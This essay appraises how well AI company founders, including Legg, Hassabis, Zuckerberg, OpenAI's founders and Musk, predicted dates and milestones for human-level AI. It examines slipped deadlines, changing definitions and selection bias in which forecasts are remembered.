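By the end of 2019, machine-learning programs could label photographs, transcribe speech and write passable paragraphs, and OpenAI had trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. But nobody had combined these abilities in one system, so the forecast did not come true by its deadline.

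In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could describe pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato couldn't hear and wasn't very good at unfamiliar tasks, though some readers took it as confirmation of Legg's forecast, about two and a half years late. By 2025 Google DeepMind was building robot controllers on top of Gemini, a model that handles pictures, sound and text. On a strict reading, that was the first good match for the forecast, more than five years after its deadline.

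Legg predicted that he would *see* a proto-AGI, which required someone to build one. Someone might have done so in 2019 if anyone had made a serious effort, but that possibility does not make his prediction correct.

This prediction is still better evidence of Legg's judgement than his famous prediction of 2028. He listed the abilities that would be combined and gave a date, which was wrong by between a third and two-thirds of the eight years he had originally allowed. He also picked the right abilities to watch, since later systems did combine them.

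Kruel had asked Legg for a milestone that would make him expect human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that learns to play a very wide range of games from what it sees and transfers its understanding from one game to another. By 2015, DeepMind had a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it had to learn each one from scratch. Transfer between games came later and gradually, so there is no agreed date from which to count the five years.

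### Hassabis's 20-year plan

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, said in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that they had thought of the company in 2010 as a 20-year project and that it was on track, which would put AGI at about 2030. But he was recalling this after 2030 had come to seem plausible, and people whose 20-year plans had fallen badly behind would be less likely to mention them.

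Legg's forecasts, which he published at the time, lend it some support. The December curve puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at about 69%. Hassabis sounded more cautious in public. In early 2015, he responded to Musk's warnings by telling reporters that AI anyone needed to worry about was decades away, though a 20-year plan then had only 15 years left. Perhaps he didn't think human-level AI would be worrying, or perhaps he was more careful with reporters than with colleagues, as Russell learned to be.

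In 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, and at Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He defines AGI as a system with all the mental abilities people have, including inventing a new scientific theory. That is close to Legg's full AGI, which would arrive in about 2031 to 2034 by Legg's figures if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. The two founders' headline dates differ by a couple of years, mostly because Legg's is for minimal AGI and Hassabis's is for something close to full AGI.

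### Zuckerberg and the senses

Mark Zuckerberg stated Facebook's goal at least three times in less than a year, and the differences decide whether he was right.

In mid-2015, Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was AI "better than humans" at the primary senses, such as vision and listening. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's Zuckerberg says robots 'better than humans' are 10 years away* turned this into a claim about robots. In November, Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) quoted a longer list of goals for the next five to ten years: "vision, hearing, language, general cognition". He added that Facebook wasn't worried about taste and smell for now.

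By April 2016, Zuckerberg had dropped general cognition from his prediction. When an analyst asked him about machine learning on a call with investors, he thought it was "possible" for computers to be better than people at seeing, hearing and language within five to ten years, according to Facebook's *Q1 FY2016 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2016). He then said this didn't mean that the computers would be "thinking or be generally better". The headline of BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* (2016) left out "possible", though the article quotes his whole sentence and calculates the period as 2021 to 2026.

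AGIRecord's *Mark Zuckerberg* marks the forecast as wrong, mainly because general cognition remains an open problem. It uses the wording of November 2015 but dates it to 2016, the year Zuckerberg explicitly excluded general thinking. It also scores a goal as a prediction. A company that misses a goal, or doesn't achieve something it called possible, hasn't necessarily said anything false.

It is still worth asking how things stood in April 2026, when his ten years ran out.

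Microsoft's network had already beaten people at ImageNet four months before the call, so Zuckerberg must have meant a broader goal for vision. AI fell short of that goal, since the best model in January 2026 still did far worse than adults on the BabyVision puzzles.

**Hearing.** Microsoft reported in October 2016 that its software transcribed a standard set of telephone conversations with a word error rate of 5.9%, the same as professional transcribers. IBM soon measured the human error rate at 5.1%, and Microsoft matched that in 2017. Machines were therefore level with people at transcribing clear telephone speech four years before the window opened. Hearing also includes following one voice in a noisy room, recognising a tune and identifying a thud upstairs as a falling book. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2% on MMAU-Pro, a 2025 test covering speech, music and other sounds. Newer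 models may do much better, but that result gives no reason to think machines had overtaken people across all of hearing.

The prediction about language came closest to being met. By April 2026, models wrote and translated English better than most adults and could pass for a person in a short chat. They were much weaker in languages with little written text, and they still invented facts. Whether this fulfils the prediction depends on which people and which language he had in mind.

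When he spoke, Facebook chose what to show people largely by looking at their friends and the pages they had liked, because its systems couldn't understand a photo or an article. He said they would be able to in five to ten years, and that Facebook could then pick interesting posts from anyone. In 2024 Meta, as the company had become, said that its recommendation system supplied about 30% of the posts in people's Facebook feeds. The change he wanted arrived on time, but not necessarily because the systems understood the posts, since a system can learn that people who watched one video tend to watch another without understanding either.

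Facebook's technology chief told Fortune (2020) that the company had been reluctant to set up a research laboratory at all. Yann LeCun founded the laboratory in 2013 with the explicit aim of human-like intelligence. The company's goal still included general cognition in 2015 but no longer did in 2016, and by 2020 Jerome Pesenti, who then ran Facebook's AI work, hated the term AGI. In 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, and a year later he was promising superintelligence.

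### What OpenAI expected in private

OpenAI's founders declined to give a date in 2015. Some of their private messages became public after Musk sued the company in 2024. These show that the founders expected to succeed but planned around resources more than dates.

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to be less open "as we get closer to building AI". In early 2017, according to the company's account, they tried to calculate how much computing power an AGI might need and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Anyone willing to guess how fast the money and chips would come could turn such a calculation into a date. The founders had good reason to make that guess privately, but the published messages are mostly about who would pay for the computers and who would control the company.

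In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk told the others that the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, was "0%. Not 1%." Seven months later Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI, and it later invested billions more, which was surely a dramatic change in resources. The forecast's condition was therefore not met, so it can't be scored, although people sometimes quote it as a spectacular failure. If OpenAI had overtaken Google on its old budget, the forecast would have received a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

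OpenAI's nearest thing to a public date in that decade came in 2019, when Greg Brockman told the Financial Times that the company would spend Microsoft's $1 billion within five years, and perhaps much faster, to build a system that could run a "brain-sized" AI model. He didn't claim that a model of that size would think like a person. OpenAI spent the money in time. But the brain has around 100 trillion connections, and if a brain-sized model needs as many adjustable numbers, GPT-3 in 2020 had less than a five-hundredth of that. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its leading models since, so we can't say how close it came.

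OpenAI became more specific in October 2025, when Altman announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might "totally fail" at them.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had met the first. By its definition, the intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security pointed out that a person still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since human interns also need help. But OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring itself. It was also predicting its own work less than a year ahead, which is much easier than predicting AGI.

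The second goal is harder to meet, and it will be just as hard for outsiders to check. In a good test, independent researchers would choose a set of open questions in advance, and judges would compare the machine's papers with people's without knowing which is which. March 2028 is close enough that people could agree on the rules now.

### Musk's moving dates

Elon Musk has given more dates than anyone else in the table. In a comment that appeared briefly online in November 2014, he said there was a risk of something "seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, or ten at most. He didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous, and the risk could have been real even if nothing dangerous happened.

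In June 2017, news outlets covering Grace and colleagues' survey reported that machines would beat people at everything by about 2060. Elon Musk replied that 2030 to 2040 was more likely. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In May 2022, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, he told Jack Dorsey that he expected AGI by 2029. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably come the next year, or within two years. In January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

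His predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. Between 2017 and 2020 he moved the date at least five years earlier and made the predicted event more demanding. In 2022 he predicted a less demanding event but dated it four years later. Since 2024 he has pushed the date back by about as much time as has passed.

The 2020 forecast failed. AI in July 2025 was better than people at many things, but "vastly smarter" is a poor description of models that lost track of a line in a children's puzzle. The same weakness counts against the two-year forecast of 2024, though a supporter could point to mathematics and argue that "smarter" never meant better at everything, since Musk didn't specify what he meant.

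A fair assessment of Elon Musk's record counts all of his predictions, because someone who gives several dates will probably have one that looks good afterwards. If AGI arrives in 2029, people will remember his tweet to Jack Dorsey, and if it arrives in 2035, they can cite his 2017 prediction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, offered in 2022 to bet Musk $100,000 against his 2029 date. Marcus proposed five tests, including following the plot of a film, writing long programs without bugs and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The cooking test is much like the benchmark that Vicarious chose for itself in 2013. Musk would win if AI could pass at least three of the tests by the end of 2029. He didn't take the bet, so his forecast still has no agreed test, though Marcus's list would work well enough for anyone else who wants to check it.

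### Why the expired dates all look too early

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has already passed was wrong. This is unsurprising, because no forecast of the date can be proved right until human-level AI arrives. If 100 founders had each picked a year at random from Legg's December curve, about 43 would have been wrong by late 2026 and none would have been right, even if the curve was perfect. A forecast of 2100 may turn out to be 60 years too late, but that can't be known yet.

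Goertzel, Voss and Musk gave dates that were too early. We can't conclude from this that company founders in general are too optimistic, because the sample leaves out founders who gave later dates.

Milestones are a fairer test, since they can come early. The surveyed researchers were too pessimistic about several language tasks, but most of the companies' own milestones came late. Cyc's reading program, Vicarious's object recognition, Legg's proto-AGI and Zuckerberg's goal for vision all missed their deadlines. OpenAI's intern is the exception, if we accept its measurements. One likely reason for the difference is that founders, unlike survey respondents, have a plan and picture it going well. But five or six cases are too few to establish that, and people remember them partly because they were bold.

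The more specifically a claim described what would be built, the easier it was to check. An outsider can tell what to look for from Legg's list of four abilities, but not from Goertzel's "positive singularity" or Musk's "smarter". If a prediction has a deadline but no test, the speaker can argue afterwards about whether it came true, especially if the speaker is a company that judges its own results.

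Changing a goal's definition can make it easier or harder to meet. Dropping general cognition made Zuckerberg's goal easier, and AGIRecord made it harder again by putting general cognition back. Legg's split between minimal and full AGI is a better description than "human-level", which he called a rather vague term in his 2011 answers to Kruel, but it can also look like a way to defend an old predicted date. The only way to avoid that suspicion is to write the definition down before the result is known.

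The companies we can score are also an unrepresentative sample. Cycorp survived for decades but made little progress toward its original goal, while Webmind closed after about three years with a design that Goertzel still believed in. We know that Webmind's schedule slipped because he published a long and unusually frank essay about it. Most founders of failed companies don't publish such essays, and their forecasts, which were probably worse on average than the surviving ones, have disappeared along with their websites. People quote Legg's 2011 post because DeepMind became famous. If the company had run out of money in 2012, hardly anyone would be checking his curve, although its accuracy would be the same.
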